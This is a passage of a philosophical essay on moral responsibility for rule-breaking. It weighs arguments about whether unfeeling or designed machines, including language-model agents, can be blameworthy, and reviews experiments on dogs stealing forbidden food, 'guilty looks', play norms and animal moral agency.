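Semler considers Floridi and Sanders's criteria highly revisionary and tries to show that a machine could meet stricter ones. She imagines philosophers helping engineers build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences that feel like something from the inside. It can still have access consciousness, meaning information is available to it for reasoning and memory. Semler thinks moral agents clearly need access consciousness, and the principle's access premise requires something similar. She asks whether moral agents also need phenomenal consciousness.

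For Semler, a moral agent can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. She examines four capacities that moral agency seems to require.

On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if beliefs, desires or intentions caused it in the right way. Semler argues that these states often don't feel like anything. For example, Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country leads her to take her passport to Zurich, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. Some theories tie desire to pleasure, but Semler replies that if pleasure comes from getting what one wants, it can't be the same thing as wanting it.

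A moral agent also needs moral concepts, which roughly means it must be able to use them accurately and combine them in new ways. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Pain is a harder concept for the robot because it would not know how pain feels. But it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

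The philosopher Rodogno disagrees, comparing the concept of moral wrongness to the concept of red. A blind person with a device that identifies the light frequencies of everything she touches could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but not those that depend on how colours look, such as connecting blue with calm. Semler answers that it would be too strict to say she has no concept of red. She could also learn that blue calms people, and study why.

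Responding to moral reasons involves noticing the relevant facts, treating them as reasons, and adjusting one's decision to fit. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a quick way home that would injure a bystander or a slower way that wouldn't. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the quick route, and take the slow one. Semler finds no step in this process that would require a robot to feel anything. It could learn that someone was in pain from a description or from their brain activity.

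The last capacity is moral understanding, for which Semler uses Hills's six abilities. These involve following explanations, giving them and drawing conclusions. The robot would not feel what other people feel (affective empathy), but it could represent their feelings accurately (cognitive empathy), and Semler thinks this would give it all the information it needs. People understand many things they haven't experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters morally, and people can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without knowing what its suffering is like.

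But all these people are conscious. Kaitlyn's belief about Switzerland may count as a belief partly because she can bring it to mind, and someone thinking about refugees can draw on their own experiences of fear and loss. Semler admits that nothing in existence has moral understanding without consciousness, so her argument is partly speculative. She falls back on the claim that anyone who thinks consciousness is necessary has to explain what it adds.

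Semler rejects consciousness as a condition of moral agency but accepts several other conditions that the principle also omits. So even if she is entirely right, her argument doesn't show that the principle is true. She says that animals and simple chatbots don't qualify as moral agents, even if consciousness isn't required. A program could obey an instruction about customer records for years without having any concept of wrongness. It would have access to the rule and a record of following it, but it would lack the capacities that Semler's robot has.

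### Reasons for something that feels nothing

Besides his claim that the abilities behind moral agency presuppose consciousness, Himma has an argument from what it means to be accountable:

1. Moral agents are accountable for their behaviour.
2. Holding an agent accountable means treating it as a fit target for praise, reward, censure and punishment.
3. These responses are rational only towards beings that can have conscious states such as pride and shame.
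4. So moral agents must be able to have conscious states.

The best reply disputes the third premise. Semler distinguishes being praiseworthy from being a suitable target for particular kinds of praise. If some praise is meant to make the agent happy, directing it at the robot is pointless, but the robot may still have done the right thing for the right reason. Blame seems similar. A teacher who deliberately abandoned a pupil and died on the way home deserved blame, even though nobody could make the teacher feel ashamed. Himma could respond that the teacher was at least capable of shame, but he would have to explain why that capacity matters apart from its effect on what blame can achieve.

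Véliz offers an explanation. She borrows the zombie from the philosophy of mind, where it means a creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way but has no experiences. A zombie might cry at a sad film without feeling sad. Véliz thinks a zombie could do good and harm but couldn't be a moral agent, and that algorithms are like zombies in some of what they do. Her argument is roughly this:

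1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, rather than merely in line with them.
2. A consideration is a reason for an agent only if it matters to the agent.
3. Nothing matters to an agent that can't feel pleasure or pain.
4. Zombies and algorithms can't feel either.
5. So they can't act for moral reasons, and they aren't morally responsible.

In Véliz's view, a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping is just following an instruction. The strain on her arms isn't a reason for the robot, because it has no idea what sore arms feel like. Similarly, if you tell a zombie that it is standing on your foot and hurting you, it may move, but it is unclear whether it is responding to the reason you gave. Véliz thinks agents need some experience of pain from which to extrapolate, though it need not be the same pain as that of the person they are hurting. People who have never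 given birth can sympathise with someone in labour.

Semler rejects the third premise. People often feel moved by a reason, but they can follow their reasoning even when they feel nothing or feel inclined to do otherwise. A tired and irritable teacher may feel no concern for the pupils and still count them because it is the right thing to do. Semler adds that an unfeeling agent could want other people to be well off. It might even want this more than it wanted anything for itself, because it would get no pleasure from satisfying its own desires.

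She also doubts that a little experience can explain as much as Véliz needs it to. Mel has been sad, but a person with depression could fairly object if Mel claimed to understand depression on that basis. That understanding seems to require learning about other people, which Semler thinks an unfeeling agent could also do. Véliz can reply that Mel's sadness gives her a starting point that the robot will never have. This is hard to settle because nobody has observed an agent that knows everything about suffering except how it feels.

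Some of Véliz's supporting evidence is weaker than it was in 2021. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, because people can only program it. People can now change what a language-model agent does by explaining in ordinary words why something matters. This makes it much harder for an observer to distinguish giving the agent a reason from giving it an instruction, though it doesn't show that the thing matters to the agent. Véliz also cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate pain better tend to be more callous. This suggests feeling pain helps people care about others' pain, though there could be other ways to learn to care.

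Her argument is strongest if Greenberg is right that an agent is blameworthy for negligence only if it has too little concern for others. A rock has no concern for anyone, but it isn't negligent. If the software agent can't care about anything, its lack of concern for the company's customers may be like the rock's. That depends on whether an agent can care by having desires it doesn't feel, as Semler thinks, or only by having feelings.

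### What a sleepwalker lacks

*Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness* (Hatcher, 2022) begins with a case in which consciousness clearly seemed to matter. One night in 1987, Ken Parks drove to his mother-in-law's home and stabbed her. It emerged at his trial that he had been sleepwalking, and the court acquitted him of murder. Hatcher also cites a survey by Shepherd about someone who is blind in half of their visual field and punches a person standing in that half. Respondents were less likely to blame the puncher than in a normal case.

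Hatcher argues that people are blameworthy only for responses to reasons they are conscious of at the time. A person can respond to a reason by acting on it or in spite of it. Zac, for example, steals a bag that he believes belongs to a poor widow, even though the belief makes it harder for him to take it. Hatcher counts this as a response to the reason. It doesn't matter that the woman is actually rich and has thrown the bag away. But if taking the bag also signals a sniper to shoot the mayor, without Zac knowing, he isn't to blame for giving the signal.

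The Parks case doesn't show that a zombie would be blameless. Parks may have been blameless because he had no experience of what he was doing, but he may also have been unable to use what he knew to control his behaviour, and a zombie wouldn't have that problem. Semler separates whether an agent must be conscious to be a moral agent from whether it must be conscious each time it acts. Parks was a moral agent when he was awake. Asleep, he was made of the same material and had learned the same rules, but a different process produced his behaviour. If the acquittal was fair, the mechanism behind an act can affect blame even when the material stays the same.

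### Meaning something and owning it

Keshet's argument against the responsibility of language models relies on meaning and commitment rather than pleasure and pain. In outline:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
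4. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity for self-attributed action.
5. So they aren't appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Intentionality here means being about something. If you see a dog in a yard and think there is a dog in the yard, your thought is about the dog and means something to you. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality, which his thermometer lacks. Self-attributed action means taking an action as one's own, so that one can stand by it or disown it.

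Only the fourth premise singles out machines. Keshet supports it by describing how language models work. Developers train them to predict the next piece of text, which teaches them statistical relations between words rather than what the words refer to. In use, a model calculates a probability for each possible next piece, and a sampling procedure selects one. Keshet argues that this is no more a choice than any other random selection. Some newer systems generate several lines of reasoning and select the most common answer, but he thinks they still don't recognise reasons as reasons.

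This description is at a low level of abstraction. Someone could also describe the teacher's brain without mentioning commitments, as cells that fire when their inputs are strong enough, but it would not follow that the teacher has none. The description of training is also incomplete. Keshet says developers don't use sampling during training, but many also use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts at a task and training favours those that score well. If the task involves working with real files, the model is learning from more than relations between words, though that doesn't prove the files mean anything to it.

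Keshet replies to functionalists that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to the system. But functionalists generally also require the system's internal states to cause one another, and its behaviour, in the right ways. A commitment might consist in such a pattern, and Keshet himself mentions one that models lack. A model may assert that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two statements. This inability is a good reason to doubt that the model is committed to either statement, but this particular reason would disappear if developers managed to give a model the ability to reconcile them.

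Keshet could say that even a perfectly consistent model wouldn't really own what it said. Sullins's reply to this sort of objection is that nobody can prove humans have intentionality in the strongest sense. He thinks it is enough if a robot's behaviour is so complex that people have to explain it in terms of intentions. This seems too generous, since people might need such explanations only because they don't know how the robot works. Still, if neither behaviour nor internal organisation could ever count as evidence of ownership, Keshet needs to explain how we know other people own what they say.

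### Guide dogs and robots

People also excuse machines by arguing that their behaviour comes from someone else. Sullins describes an experiment by Selmer Bringsjord with a robot called PERI, which either holds a globe, representing a good act, or drops it, representing a bad one. People wrote the program that determines which it does. Adding a random element would make PERI less predictable but no freer, so Bringsjord concludes that it isn't a moral agent. Sullins objects that culture, education and brain chemistry shape people's goals too, so if being shaped by something else ruled out responsibility, nobody could be responsible.

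Sullins compares robots with guide dogs. He thinks we can call dogs a technology because people have bred them for their own purposes for thousands of years. But when a guide dog helps a blind person, we praise the dog as well as its trainer. This doesn't fit the usual model in which a person uses a tool and gets all the credit or blame. Sullins thought some robots already had more in common with a guide dog than with a hammer, though none was as cognitively capable as a dog.

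Praise for guide dogs is weak evidence that they are morally responsible, since people may praise a dog to encourage it or because they are fond of it. Sullins suggests that things that perform their function well have a moral value equal to that of the actions they make possible, but this would also apply to a reliable pacemaker. More contentiously, he suggests that a dog has wants of its own and enough autonomy to have some small responsibilities.

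Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, accepts that guide dogs have some moral responsibility but denies that robots do. A dog has behavioural tendencies before anyone trains it, whereas people create a machine's behaviour from the start. Her evidence is that dogs of the same breed tend to behave similarly even in different homes. She thinks a nature independent of human influence suggests some agency and free will, and that anything without such a nature is exempt from responsibility.

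Balogh argues that a machine is exempt because someone designed it on purpose, and she considers several objections. Trainers and breeders shape dogs, but she replies that they have to work with biological material that has its own tendencies and limits. Some machines learn from experience, but she says they do so only within conditions their designers set. One might also say that natural selection designed the dog, but she answers that nobody can show it had any intention.

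The evidence about breeds is a problem for her argument, because people created many of the differences between breeds by choosing which dogs to mate. The similarities within a breed show that heredity matters, but not that a dog's nature is independent of human influence. The claim that designers determine everything a machine learns is also less plausible for language models, since their developers may intend one rule and instil another.

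Deliberate design doesn't seem to exempt people from blame either. Suppose parents chose every gene in an embryo because they wanted a punctual child, and the child became a teacher who skipped the head count to leave on time. It would be strange to say this teacher couldn't be to blame. Balogh could reply that the parents were still working with biological material. But the obvious reason for blaming the teacher is what the teacher can understand and do as an adult, and a machine might one day be able to do the same.

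### Creating an agent and manipulating one

In his 2008 post, Yudkowsky also argues that being created for a purpose doesn't remove responsibility. He imagines John standing outside a burning orphanage, torn between fear and duty. One version of John runs away, while a slightly different version goes in and saves a toddler. Even if an alien built John knowing which he would do, Yudkowsky thinks John is just as responsible, because he still has to weigh the danger against the children's lives. Likewise, if an alien had created Lenin knowing that he would enslave millions, the alien would be a bigger "jerk" than Lenin, but Lenin would be just as much to blame as before.

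Yudkowsky assumes that Lenin makes his decisions in the ordinary human way, without an alien mechanism overriding them. In Himma's example of overriding, someone injects another person with a drug that makes them uncontrollably angry. The principle can excuse the drugged person too, because the drug has taken away their ability to follow the rule.

Manipulation that leaves a person's abilities intact is a harder case. Suppose a neuroscientist secretly rewrites a conscientious teacher's values overnight. The next day, the teacher remembers the head-count rule and could easily follow it, but no longer cares enough about the pupils to bother. A colleague who has become equally indifferent through years of cutting corners skips the count too. The two teachers now have the same knowledge, abilities and attitudes, so under the principle they are equally culpable. Greenberg's quality-of-will condition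 doesn't distinguish them either. Yet many people would excuse the manipulated teacher, at least on the first day.

Some incompatibilists, who think that nobody can be responsible if determinism is true, use cases like this in an argument:

1. The manipulated teacher isn't to blame.
2. If determinism is true, causes beyond people's control fix everyone's values, and there is no relevant difference between this and what the neuroscientist did.
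3. So if determinism is true, nobody is to blame.

A compatibilist could reject the first premise and blame the manipulated teacher, much as Yudkowsky blames Lenin. Or they could reject the second, for example by saying that the neuroscientist bypassed the teacher's ability to consider and reject new values. A strict upbringing also influences people's values, but usually leaves them some ability to question what they have learned.

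If this difference matters, responsibility depends partly on an agent's history. Alfred Mele defends a view of this kind, and Hakli and Mäkelä apply it to robots in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. They argue that, on Mele's account, having been engineered would undermine a robot's autonomy, and therefore its responsibility, even if it had all the capacities that moral agency usually requires.

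But building an agent isn't obviously like rewriting one. The neuroscientist overrode values that the teacher already had. A new robot has no earlier values to override, much like a baby, who doesn't choose its first values either. People may become responsible for their values later because they have had opportunities to revise them. Véliz says something similar in a footnote. Her objection to algorithms is that they have no feelings to help them change their programming, whereas someone with a religious education might feel dissatisfied and change the course of their life. She doesn't object to the programming itself, since genes and culture program people in some ways too.

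If responsibility for one's values depends on having had opportunities to revise them, a designed agent could become responsible for its values by examining them over many years. An agent that starts every job exactly as its developers left it has had no such opportunity. Many language-model agents are close to this, because they start each job with the same trained network and, at most, some notes from earlier jobs.

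An agent's history also matters as evidence, even for someone who agrees with Yudkowsky about Lenin. If a saboteur retrained the software agent last night, its dozens of successful jobs show only what it could do before the retraining. A routine update by the developer could create the same problem.

### Which differences can the principle ignore?

Material is the easiest difference to ignore: being made of silicon gives the teacher's copy no excuse.

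Ignoring mechanism is riskier. Suppose we replaced the teacher with a machine that stores a ready-made response to every possible situation on a school trip. Nobody could build one, because there are far too many situations, but suppose it counts the pupils perfectly on a hundred trips, then leaves the beach without counting because of a misprint in one entry. On every trip, the machine just found the entry for the situation and did what it said, without ever weighing the tide against the timetable.

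This machine has the rule in its table and an excellent record of following it, so it is culpable under the principle. That seems wrong, because the machine doesn't respond to reasons. A person with the same record could deserve blame for the same omission. The principle can therefore ignore a difference in mechanism only if the two mechanisms give their agents the same relevant capacities, and a record of compliance may not show whether they do. If Véliz is right, the capacity to feel is one of those capacities, and the unfeeling robot isn't culpable either.

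The principle can't ignore history altogether, unless we are willing to blame the manipulated teacher as much as the colleague who cut corners. But having a designer doesn't seem to be enough to exempt an agent from blame. The human who was assembled last week may have had too little time to revise the values they started with, but if they had been teaching for twenty years, that would be a poor excuse for forgetting to count.

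## Dogs and other animals that break rules

Some of the doubts about machines don't apply to dogs. Dogs' brains work much like ours, nobody programmed their behaviour, and few people doubt that they feel pain and fear. So if a dog that takes forbidden food isn't culpable, there must be another reason. The dog may have had no access to the rule or been unable to follow it, or it may have been able to access and follow the rule but lacked something else that blame requires.

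### Obeying while someone is watching

Call, Bräuer and colleagues (2003), in *Domestic dogs (Canis familiaris) are sensitive to the attentional state of humans*, forbade twelve dogs to take a piece of food in plain view. The experimenter then either watched the dog, left the room, turned her back, closed her eyes or busied herself with something else. The dogs took less food when she watched them, and in most of the other conditions they behaved clearly differently from when she was watching.

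In *Obey or Not Obey?*, Schwab and Huber (2006) tested 16 dogs in their own living rooms with their own owners, because the experimenter in earlier work was a stranger and the dogs couldn't know what would follow from disobeying her. The owner told the dog to lie down, then for a minute either watched it, read, watched television, sat with their back to it or left the room. In a third of the trials, the dog's favourite food was on the floor 1.5 metres away. When there was food, the dogs got up more often if the owner had left than if the owner was watching. Even without food, they got up sooner if the owner left or turned away, so the food wasn't the only reason they disobeyed.

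These dogs had been told to lie down, but not to leave the food alone. Schwab and Huber had also selected them for obeying only under supervision. They started with 41 dogs and dropped five that didn't stay down reliably enough and 13 that didn't take the food within a minute of the owner leaving. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how common this pattern is among dogs. Some of those 13 may have been obeying the command unsupervised, although others may just have been too lazy or anxious to move.

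These results fit several accounts of what the dogs had learned. They may have known they weren't supposed to get up, and done it when they could get away with it. They may have learned that a command applies only while someone is paying attention. Or they may have learned no rule, only that going for food while a person is watching tends to end badly.

### Dark rooms and noisy tunnels

A dog might hold back just because it can see a pair of eyes. To test this, Kaminski, Pitsch and Tomasello (2013), in *Dogs steal in the dark*, used one lamp to light the person who had forbidden the food and another to light the food itself. Twenty-eight dogs had 16 trials each. Huber and Lonardo (2023), in *Canine perspective-taking*, a review of such experiments, give these averages:

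| What the lamps lit | Trials in which dogs took the food |
|---|---|
| Neither the person nor the food | 83% |
| Only the person | 66% |
| Only the food | 60% |
| Both | 41% |

The dogs took the food about twice as often in the dark as with both lamps on, although National Geographic reported that they were four times as likely to. The rates with only the food lit and only the person lit were too close to conclude much from, but the dogs hesitated longer when only the food was lit. In a control experiment, the person left the room, and dogs then took lit food faster than unlit food. So the light on the food put them off only when someone was in the room who might see them take it.

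Dogs also seem to take account of what people can hear. Bräuer, Keckeisen and colleagues (2013), in *Domestic dogs conceal auditory but not visual information from others*, let 67 dogs reach food by a silent route or a noisy one. When the experimenter had forbidden the food and stayed nearby, 87% of the dogs chose the silent route. Only 53% did so when she had forbidden it and left, and 44% when she had encouraged them to take it. Dislike of the noise alone evidently doesn't explain this difference. But the dogs showed no clear preference for an opaque tunnel that would hide what they were doing over a see-through one, even with the experimenter there.

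In *Canine perspective taking*, Huber, van der Wolf and colleagues (2025) first let each dog explore a room with two feeding places. The dog could see a woman chopping carrots through a gap in a curtain from only one of them. She later put sausage in both places and forbade the dog to take it. During the test she stayed outside while a loudspeaker played either chopping or street noise. Of the 36 dogs that heard chopping, 28 went first to the place from which they had not been able to see her. Of the 37 that heard street noise, 20 did, about what chance would produce.

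Each dog took this test only once, so it couldn't have learned the right answer by trial and error in the laboratory. But it may already have had a rule of thumb, such as "people interfere where I can see them", and followed it without thinking about what the woman could see. Huber and colleagues accept that their data can't distinguish these explanations. *Popperian Dogs*, a 2026 review of reasoning in dogs, reports that dogs constantly monitor people to find out what they will do next, which would give them many chances to learn such rules.

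Other results limit how much insight we can credit dogs with. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, found that dogs took longer to steal food when the experimenter was in the room, but didn't prefer the piece that a barrier hid from her. But Neilands, Hassall and colleagues (2020), in *Watching eyes do not stop dogs stealing food*, found that dogs were no slower to steal in front of pictures of eyes than in front of pictures of flowers, so their caution isn't just a reflex that anything resembling an eye can trigger.

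Sneaking doesn't prove a guilty mind. People who hide what they are doing often know that it is against the rules, but animals also hide things when there is no rule to break. Huber and colleagues modelled their experiment on one in which ravens storing food took account of whether a rival they could hear, but not see, might be watching through a peephole. Nobody had forbidden the ravens to store food, and they just didn't want to lose it. A dog that takes the silent route may similarly know only that people take food away from dogs they catch.

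Even a dog that understood perfectly what its owner can see and hear might not have access to the owner's rule. It would know when it was likely to be stopped, and that would help it steal whether or not it knew that stealing was forbidden.

### Could the dog have left it alone?

The same experiments provide some evidence about dogs' ability to obey. Before the test with the carrots, each dog had to leave the sausage alone for 20 seconds while the woman who had forbidden it stayed in the room, looking at a stopwatch. If the dog went for the sausage, she took both plates away and started again, up to ten times. Only nine of the 108 dogs recruited dropped out because they failed this trial. Most pet dogs can evidently resist a piece of sausage for a short time, at least after some practice and with the person who forbade it still in the room.

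This procedure could also have taught them that going for the sausage in her presence was pointless. The next stage was more revealing because the woman forbade the sausage and then left for 30 seconds, while the dog's owner stayed in the room wearing a blindfold. Thirteen dogs still didn't take the sausage in as many as eight attempts, and the researchers sent them home because they wanted dogs that would steal. These dogs are the most relevant to the principle because they may have been able to follow the rule without anyone watching, although a dog that was nervous in a strange laboratory would have behaved the same way.

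The dogs that did steal may still have been unable to hold back. In a 2014 study, Emily Bray, Evan MacLean and Brian Hare gave pet dogs three tests of self-control. In one, a dog had to go round to the open end of a transparent cylinder instead of straight towards the food it could see inside. Dogs that did well on one test didn't reliably do well on the others. Self-control in dogs may therefore be a set of abilities specific to particular situations, and a dog that waits patiently in front of its owner may be much worse at waiting in an empty kitchen.

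Self-control may also weaken with use. In 2010, Holly Miller and colleagues reported that dogs gave up sooner on an impossible food puzzle if they had just obeyed a command to sit and stay for ten minutes than if they had spent the ten minutes in a cage. Large attempts to reproduce a similar effect in people have failed, so this result calls for some caution. If it is right, a dog that has already left the food alone for ten minutes has a less fair opportunity to resist for another ten.

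Unlike the driver who slows down only for speed cameras, a dog may find a rule against taking food harder to follow when nobody is there. A person's presence might give the dog a reason to hold back, but it might also make holding back easier, perhaps by distracting the dog from the food. An owner could find out which by leaving the dog alone with the food and seeing whether it waits for a better reward.

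### The guilty look

Many owners come home to a dog with its head down and its ears back, find a chewed slipper, and conclude that the dog knew it had done wrong. If they are right, the dog can recognise afterwards that it broke a rule, which requires more than a fear of being caught in the act.

In 2009 the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz tested whether dogs' guilty look follows a misdeed or a scolding. Owners told their dogs not to eat a treat and left the room. An experimenter then either let the dog have the treat or took it away. When the owners came back, they heard a sometimes false account of what the dog had done, and they scolded dogs they believed had disobeyed. The dogs showed no more guilty behaviour when they had eaten the treat than when they hadn't. They showed more when they were scolded, especially if they had done nothing wrong.

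Owners often object that their dogs look guilty *before* anyone tells them off. Julie Hecht, Ádám Miklósi and Márta Gácsi tested this in 2012. They established a rule that food on a table was not for the dog, gave each dog a chance to break it while its owner was out of the room, and watched how the dog greeted the owner afterwards. Dogs that had taken the food didn't behave any more guiltily than dogs that had left it. Some owners seemed able to tell whether their dog had taken the food, but this ability disappeared once the researchers allowed for what owners already expected of their dogs.

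A dog might also react to the evidence, such as an empty plate, without remembering that it ate the food. Ljerka Ostojić and colleagues tested this in 2015 by varying whether the dog had eaten the forbidden food and whether the food was missing when the owner returned. They then asked the owners whether their dog looked guilty. Neither factor affected the owners' answers.

The simplest explanation of a dog's guilty look is that the dog is responding to an angry person, or to signs that a person is about to become angry. The look may be a way of making peace. Simoneau-Gilbert (2025), in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, cites a study in which dogs that had just been scolded came closer to their owners, gazed at them and wagged their tails.

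These experiments undermine one argument for blaming dogs, but they don't show that dogs lack access to rules. A motorist can knowingly break the speed limit and feel no guilt. A dog might likewise recognise that it has broken a rule and feel nothing about it, or feel something that doesn't show in its ears and tail. The experiments do mean that an owner can't use a guilty look to tell which rule the dog had learned.

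### Moral reasons without responsibility

The philosophical debate about animals is mostly about helping others rather than obeying rules. In experiments published in 1964, rhesus monkeys could get food by operating a device that also gave another monkey a painful electric shock. Simoneau-Gilbert reports that most refrained from using it, and that one went without food for five days and another for twelve. A widely shared video from Chile shows a dog weaving through traffic to drag an injured dog to safety.

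These are the sort of animals that Rowlands counts as moral subjects. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, sets out his argument in detail. Simplified, it goes like this:

1. A moral subject is a being that moral considerations can motivate.
2. An emotion can provide this kind of motive if it is a reliable response to something good or bad, such as another animal's distress.
3. An animal can have such an emotion without being able to think "this is bad".
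4. Some animals have such emotions.
5. So some animals are moral subjects.

For Rowlands, being responsible requires more. A moral agent has to understand what it is doing, the likely results, and how to evaluate them. The dog on the road doesn't understand these things nearly as well as an adult human does, so its rescue can be morally good without the dog deserving praise.

Nomy Arpaly doesn't think that acting for moral reasons takes reflection or self-scrutiny. In *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that helping him is wrong, and Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he is responding to what makes it right. But she doubts that a dog's mind can keep track of things like respect for persons, or even friendship, as quite unsophisticated people can. She thinks a dog may come close to responding to moral reasons without ever quite doing so.

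Delon uses theories like Arpaly's to challenge Rowlands. According to these theories, people are responsible for acts that express good will, ill will or indifference, and an act can do this without reflection, as Huck's does. If the Chilean dog was moved by the badness of its companion's suffering, it seems to have shown good will, and so to be responsible. Rowlands must then accept either that some animals are responsible for what they do or that their motives are moral only in a weaker sense. Delon concludes that animals are either "less moral or more responsible" than many in this debate claim.

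Rowlands defends his middle category with the case of two ten-year-old English boys who abducted and murdered a small child in 1993. He thinks their motives were plainly evil but that they were too young to be responsible. Delon replies that if the motives were evil, a quality-of-will theory implies that the boys were responsible to some degree, and a court did convict them.

As Delon acknowledges, this dilemma has force only for someone who accepts that quality of will is enough for responsibility. Rowlands can say that understanding is necessary too, but he then has to explain why blame requires understanding when moral motivation does not. One possible answer comes from Gary Watson, who thinks that blaming someone involves making a demand of them, which is pointless if they can't understand it. That would explain why it makes no sense to *express* blame to a dog, but it is less obviously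 a reason to think the dog isn't at fault.

Delon is sympathetic to a compromise in which an act can reflect well or badly on an animal, so that we can truthfully call the animal brave or vicious, without giving us standing to demand that it answer for what it did. He also suggests that some animals may follow norms that aren't moral. This suggestion fits the case of forbidden food much better than anything in Rowlands, because a dog looking at cheese on the kitchen floor doesn't face anyone's distress, and eating the cheese would hurt nobody. Even if Rowlands is right about the dog on the road, it doesn't follow that dogs have moral reasons to leave cheese alone.

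### Rules among dogs

Asia Ferrin takes the first option in Delon's dilemma and accepts that some animals are morally responsible. She argues that empathy is enough for acting on moral reasons, and that apes, elephants and whales have it to various degrees. But she thinks people may not be in a position to hold these animals responsible, because we can't communicate with them well enough and don't share enough of their social lives. The animals may be responsible only to one another. Delon points out that people may still be able to hold pets responsible, since pets share our lives and understand some of what we tell them.

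In *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency*, Behdadi (2020) starts from what animals do together rather than what goes on in their minds. On this approach, a moral agent is anyone who takes part in a practice of holding others to norms and responding when others hold them to norms. Behdadi argues that dogs, wolves and coyotes take part in such a practice when they play.

A dog that wants to play crouches on its front legs with its rear in the air, a signal known as a play bow. If the other dog isn't looking, the first dog barks or paws at it before bowing. Play includes biting and growling, so it works only if both sides hold back. Stronger dogs bite less hard than they could, and dogs take turns losing. When one bites too hard, the other may stop and cock its head, and the offender often bows again, as if to make clear that it was only playing. Other canids may avoid or chase away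 those that keep hurting their playmates, or that signal play and then attack, though they give youngsters more leeway.

A play bite that is too hard is a better candidate for neglect than the stolen food. The dog has moderated its bite hundreds of times with many partners, which is good evidence that it has learned the rule and can follow it. It bites too hard because it gets overexcited, without waiting for anyone to turn their back. This at least resembles a teacher who gets caught up in something and forgets the count.

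Play also has a simpler explanation. Dogs may avoid rough partners because being bitten hurts, and rough dogs may learn to be gentler because they enjoy playing and want it to continue. Neither requires a dog to think that another has broken a rule. But human practices of blame also depend partly on people wanting to keep their friends, so this explanation doesn't exclude Behdadi's. It matters whether dogs penalise accidental bites less than deliberate ones, because if they didn't, their reactions would look more like avoiding a hot stove than like blame.

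In a later paper, *Blame as participant anger* (2024), Behdadi separates two roles a participant can have. The claimant blames, and the defendant receives the blame. Adult humans can usually take both roles, but Behdadi thinks some beings may be able to be only claimants. One example is Molly, a dog resting on a sofa when a visitor tries to pat her head. She ducks, pushes at his hand with her muzzle, growls, and finally snaps at the air. Another is Nour, a three-year-old who cries angrily at her father when he rinses the beaters out of habit after promising she could lick off the icing.

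Behdadi thinks that Molly and Nour, through their anger, may be telling a particular person that he should have treated them better. A sceptic would say they are merely frustrated, like someone kicking a broken vending machine. Even if Behdadi is right, it doesn't follow that Molly could be to blame for anything herself, because the ability to object to how others behave is different from the ability to govern one's own behaviour by the same standard. Behdadi allows that dogs and toddlers may be unfit targets of most or all blame.

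### Responsible for some things but not for negligence

Simoneau-Gilbert argues that moral agency comes in degrees. It involves several capacities, which develop gradually in children, and any precise line between moral agents and other beings would be arbitrary. Some animals have a few of these capacities to a limited extent, so they are moral agents to a limited extent. She also distinguishes moral agency from responsibility. Very young babies become distressed when they hear others in distress. She thinks this gives them access to the badness of suffering but isn't enough to make them responsible for anything.

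Rowlands had argued against this kind of view with the example of Babe, a pig who steals turnips. He thought that if Babe were even slightly a moral agent, we ought to punish her slightly. Simoneau-Gilbert replies that being responsible to a lesser degree can mean being responsible for fewer things. Babe might be responsible for biting someone without provocation, because she may be able to grasp that biting hurts. She probably can't grasp what is wrong with eating someone else's turnips. By the same reasoning, the dog would not be responsible for taking the cheese but might be responsible for biting a child.

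She thinks we may sometimes be justified in blaming pets, partly because they can understand what we want. Studies she cites suggest that dogs understand about 30 words on average, and a few highly trained ones more than 200. In another study, 13 of 15 dogs valued praise from their owners at least as much as food. But she argues that neither pets nor very young children can be responsible for negligence, because avoiding it requires foreseeing the possible consequences of what one does and controlling oneself accordingly.

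In Simoneau-Gilbert's view, a dog could be to blame for an act of ill will and yet be incapable of negligence. This is almost the reverse of the principle, on which a rule-breaker is guilty of at least neglect. Her reasoning is persuasive when the harm is remote, because no dog could foresee that knocking over a bin might attract rats next month. It is less persuasive for immediate effects, since a dog that has learned that hard bites end the game can apparently foresee at least that much. So a dog may be capable of carelessness, but only about the small range of things it has learned from direct experience.

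### Which premise fails for the dog?

A dog that eats forbidden food as soon as its owner turns away has broken the owner's rule. But its behavior doesn't show whether it learned that rule or only a narrower one against eating the food while the owner watches, or whether it can hold back when unwatched. This dog therefore isn't culpable under the principle, which requires both access and ability to be demonstrable. This doesn't show that the dog is innocent, since it might know exactly what the owner meant.

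An owner could get better evidence by testing the dog repeatedly while it is alone. Suppose the owner hides a camera in the kitchen, tells the dog to leave a plate of food, and goes out for ten minutes. They do this on thirty evenings, sometimes in other rooms and with other food, and the dog never touches the plate. On the thirty-first evening it eats the food. The earlier evenings show that the dog can hold back alone in similar conditions, so a rule against taking food only while watched no longer explains its behavior, unless it knows about cameras. If nothing unusual happened on the last evening, such as a missed dinner, the dog seems to have broken a rule that it had access to and could follow.

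Following a house rule doesn't require understanding its purpose. Even if the dog had only acquired a habit of ignoring food after hearing certain words, following the rule requires little more than that.

So someone who doesn't blame this dog has to reject the wide reading of the makeup premise and hold that blame requires something besides access and ability. Rowlands would say that the dog lacks understanding. The quality-of-will condition gives a different reason. Eating the cheese isn't a sign that the dog cares too little about its owner. It may be devoted to the owner and have no idea that the cheese matters to anyone. The second explanation seems better because it also explains why people react differently to a dog that attacks a child it knows well.

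### A child who breaks the same rule

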